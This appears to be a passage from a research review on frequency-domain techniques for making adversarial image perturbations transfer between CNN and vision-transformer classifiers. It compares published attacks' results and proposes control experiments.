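| Version | Transformers (%) | Ordinary CNNs (%) | Adversarially trained CNNs (%) |
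|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.7 | 30.4 | 21.3 |
| HFA | 71.2 | 52.2 | 42.9 |
| GNS | 75.7 | 49.4 | 36.7 |
| Both | 83.9 | 63.4 | 52.4 |

HFA alone adds between 21 and 22 points for each group of targets. It helps transformers as much as ordinary CNNs, but it should help the CNNs more if a ViT's gradient is too weak in the high band to fool them. It also helps adversarially trained CNNs as much, although earlier experiments found them less vulnerable to high frequencies. Because the gain is so even, it looks more like a general improvement in transfer than a better match between an attack's frequencies and its target's.

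Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Samples through Frequency-Domain Attenuation*, weaken low frequencies instead of strengthening high ones. They argue that attacks rely too much on low frequencies, as a network can on a few large weights. Just as weight decay shrinks those weights during training, their method shrinks the low-frequency part of the input's Fourier transform before reconstructing the input. They report improvements of about 1.5% to 8.7% over the original attacks, but this range does not separate CNN targets from ViT targets. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via High-Frequency Augmentation and Hierarchical-Gradient Fusion*, augment the high frequencies.

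### Random changes to the whole spectrum

An attack can get similar benefits without favouring either band. The spectrum simulation attack of Long and colleagues creates altered copies with

$$T(x)=D^{-1}\big(D(x+\xi)\odot M\big),$$

where each entry of $M$ is a random number between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$. With $\rho=0.5$, one copy might contain a wave at 60% of its normal strength and another at 140%. On average, the mask leaves every frequency at its original strength. The attack then averages the surrogate's gradients over the copies.

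Long and colleagues designed the copies to imitate different surrogate models. They measured how strongly each frequency in an image affected a model's loss and found large differences even among CNNs such as Inception v3, Inception v4 and ResNet-152, which a single "CNN preference" for one band would not explain. They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible photographs and on models that included six ordinary CNNs and nine defences. Compared with the best earlier attacks, success rose by 6.3 to 12.2 points on ordinary models and by 5.6 to 23.1 points on defended ones.

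The results on ViTs come from Zhu and colleagues, who used spectrum simulation as a baseline. With ViT-B/16 as the source model, it fooled the seven other transformers on 72.5% of images, the four ordinary CNNs on 59.1% and the three adversarially trained CNNs on 52.7%. All three figures are higher than those for HFA alone. The two attacks use similar noise and random multipliers, but only HFA has a mask that favours high frequencies. Unless some other setting weakened HFA, the mask helped little or even did harm.

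### Borrowing frequencies from other images

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, replace part of the spectrum with content from another photograph. They argue that ordinary training makes CNNs overfit high-frequency details, and that attacks on these CNNs inherit the problem. Their "hard" version keeps the low band of the attacked image $x$ and takes the high band from a photograph $x'$ of another class:

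$$\mathrm{HMFI}(x)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}_L(x)+\mathcal{F}_H(x')\big)+\xi.$$

A picture of a cat might keep its outline and coarse markings but gain the finest details of a photograph of a bus. These details change from copy to copy, so the surrogate's gradient depends less on any one set. A "soft" version blends the two images' high-frequency bands in random proportions. At each step, the attack averages 15 gradients, one for each combination of three other photographs and five brightness scales.

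With Inception v3 as the surrogate, plain MI-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 40.3% of images, the hard version on 80.7% and the soft version on 82.4%. Both versions also beat Admix, which mixes in whole images rather than frequency bands, on ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. Replacing the high band therefore helps attacks made on CNNs transfer to both CNNs and vision transformers, but this attack also uses more gradients per step than MI-FGSM.

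Transfer to ordinary CNNs gained most from the borrowed high frequencies, while transfer to adversarially trained CNNs gained most from the noise. Qian and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary models favour local features and robust models favour global ones, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability*, found a direct conflict between targets. They use wavelets to split the original image into a low part $x_L$ and a high part $x_H$, and mix features inside the surrogate:

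$$\hat f=a\,f(x_L)+b\,f(x_H)+c\,f(\tilde x),\qquad a+b+c=1.$$

$f$ stands for the features at a randomly chosen layer, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are random weights, and $\tilde x$ is the current adversarial image. The low-frequency version of the attack replaces $\tilde x$ with its low-frequency part. Mixing in features of the clean image makes it harder for the attack to succeed by disturbing only a few of the surrogate's features.

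Weng and colleagues divided ten attack steps between the full image and its low-frequency part in different proportions. Using more steps on the full image raised success on four ordinary CNNs and lowered it on four adversarially trained ones. This held with both Inception v3 and ResNet-101 as surrogates. Their combined attack takes several low-frequency steps, computes full-image gradients along the way, and uses both sets of gradients for the final update.

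All eight targets in this experiment were CNNs, so architecture cannot explain the conflict. "Attack the low frequencies" was good advice for one kind of training and bad advice for the other. An average over both kinds could make the advice appear right or wrong depending on the mix of targets.

### Filtering an input also filters its gradient

Papers that seem to disagree may be changing different things. An attack can filter the image before the surrogate sees it, filter the gradient afterwards, or do both without saying so. Suppose an attack shows the surrogate a filtered image $\tilde x=D^{-1}(m\odot D(x))$. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the filtered image, the gradient with respect to the original is

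$$\nabla_x J=D^{-1}\big(m\odot D(g)\big).$$

The same mask now filters the gradient. If the mask removes a frequency, changing that frequency in the original image cannot affect the surrogate's output, so the gradient has no component at that frequency.

The hard version of Qian and colleagues' attack replaces the high frequencies of the attacked image with those of other photographs, so the image's own high band never reaches the surrogate. The gradient with respect to the attacked image therefore contains only low frequencies before the sign step. This makes the advice to change the high frequencies of the input partly equivalent to the advice to keep only the low frequencies of the gradient.

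HFA is also called a "high-frequency" method, but it works differently. Zhu and colleagues' formula takes the gradient with respect to the altered copy, not the original image, so the mask changes the surrogate's input without weakening the low frequencies of the gradient. If their attack differentiated through the mask, the lowest frequencies of the gradient would shrink to a quarter of their strength.

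The labels "low" and "high" also depend on the cutoff. Qian and colleagues got the best transfer when the low band extended to 100 cycles per image. On the 299-pixel images in this dataset, that is 0.33 cycles per pixel, so the low band includes every wave longer than about 3 pixels, which would cover most visible texture. Weng and colleagues' wavelet split falls at about 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 4 pixels, so a pattern that repeats every 3.5 pixels is low-frequency in the first attack and mainly high-frequency in the second.

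### Less overfitting to the surrogate

Several of these methods can also work by reducing overfitting, whichever band they change. Imagine that the gradient from each altered copy is $s+e_i$. The part $s$ would also raise the loss of other models, while $e_i$ affects only the surrogate and changes from copy to copy. If the surrogate-specific parts are unrelated to one another and to $s$, and each is $k$ times as long as $s$, averaging $N$ copies gives a gradient at an angle $\theta$ to $s$, where

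$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2/N}}.$$

With $k=3$, a single copy has a cosine of 0.32, so the attack mostly follows details specific to the surrogate. With 20 copies, the cosine rises to 0.83. The formula doesn't depend on frequency, so randomising the low band, the high band or both would help if it changed $e_i$ more than $s$.

Averaging does not remove all the surrogate-specific details from real gradients, because copies of the same image share many of them. Adding copies also has diminishing returns. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of copies from 5 to 20 in their complete attack, the average success rate rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%. One likely reason is that the attack draws new copies at each of its ten steps, so even five per step give 50 in total.

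Frequency can still matter in this explanation. If surrogate-specific details lie mainly in the high band, disrupting that band should remove more of them. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* argues more generally that perturbations transfer poorly when they depend too much on particular spectral patterns. Neither version requires CNNs to prefer texture or ViTs to prefer shape.

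Reduced overfitting to the surrogate is consistent with HFA's equal gains on all three groups of targets, and it explains why spectrum simulation works without choosing a band. It does not explain the conflict in Weng and colleagues' results, because a perturbation less specific to the surrogate should have transferred better to both ordinary and adversarially trained CNNs. It also does not easily explain why LTA gained on transformers but not on CNNs. These results suggest that the target's vulnerable frequencies matter too, at least in some comparisons.

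### Controls that could decide

The simplest control missing from HFA is a reversed mask, with weights that fall from 1 to 1/4 instead of rising. A flat mask would provide a second comparison. If all three versions transferred equally well, the improvement would come from the random variation. If the original mask did best only on CNN targets, that would support the idea that a ViT surrogate's gradient needs more high-frequency energy.

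For attacks that filter gradients, an experimenter could compare low-band and high-band masks with random masks that keep scattered groups of frequencies from across the spectrum and the same share of the gradient's energy. Matching the number of frequencies would not be enough, because a few strong frequencies can contain more energy than thousands of weak ones. The experimenter would also have to measure the perturbation after the sign step, which moves energy between bands, and rescale it so that every version has the same total energy and stays within the same $\epsilon$.

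A fair comparison would either put a hard limit on LTA's perturbations or loosen the limits on the other attacks. Raising BFA's limit from 16/255 to about 27/255 would roughly match LTA's perturbation energy. If LTA then kept most of its 13.7-point lead on transformers, perturbation size would be an unlikely explanation for the lead. A further test could keep the latent code but add high-frequency noise of equal energy to the perturbations from LTA and the other attacks, to check whether LTA's advantage remains when no perturbation is purely smooth.

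All of these tests need CNN and ViT surrogates, the same number of gradients per step, and separate results for ordinary and adversarially trained targets of both architectures. If the frequency account is right, low-band masks should help CNN surrogates mainly against ViTs, and high-band masks should help ViT surrogates mainly against CNNs. If overfitting alone explained the gains, random masks would work about as well as either, and the gains would appear against both CNNs and ViTs.
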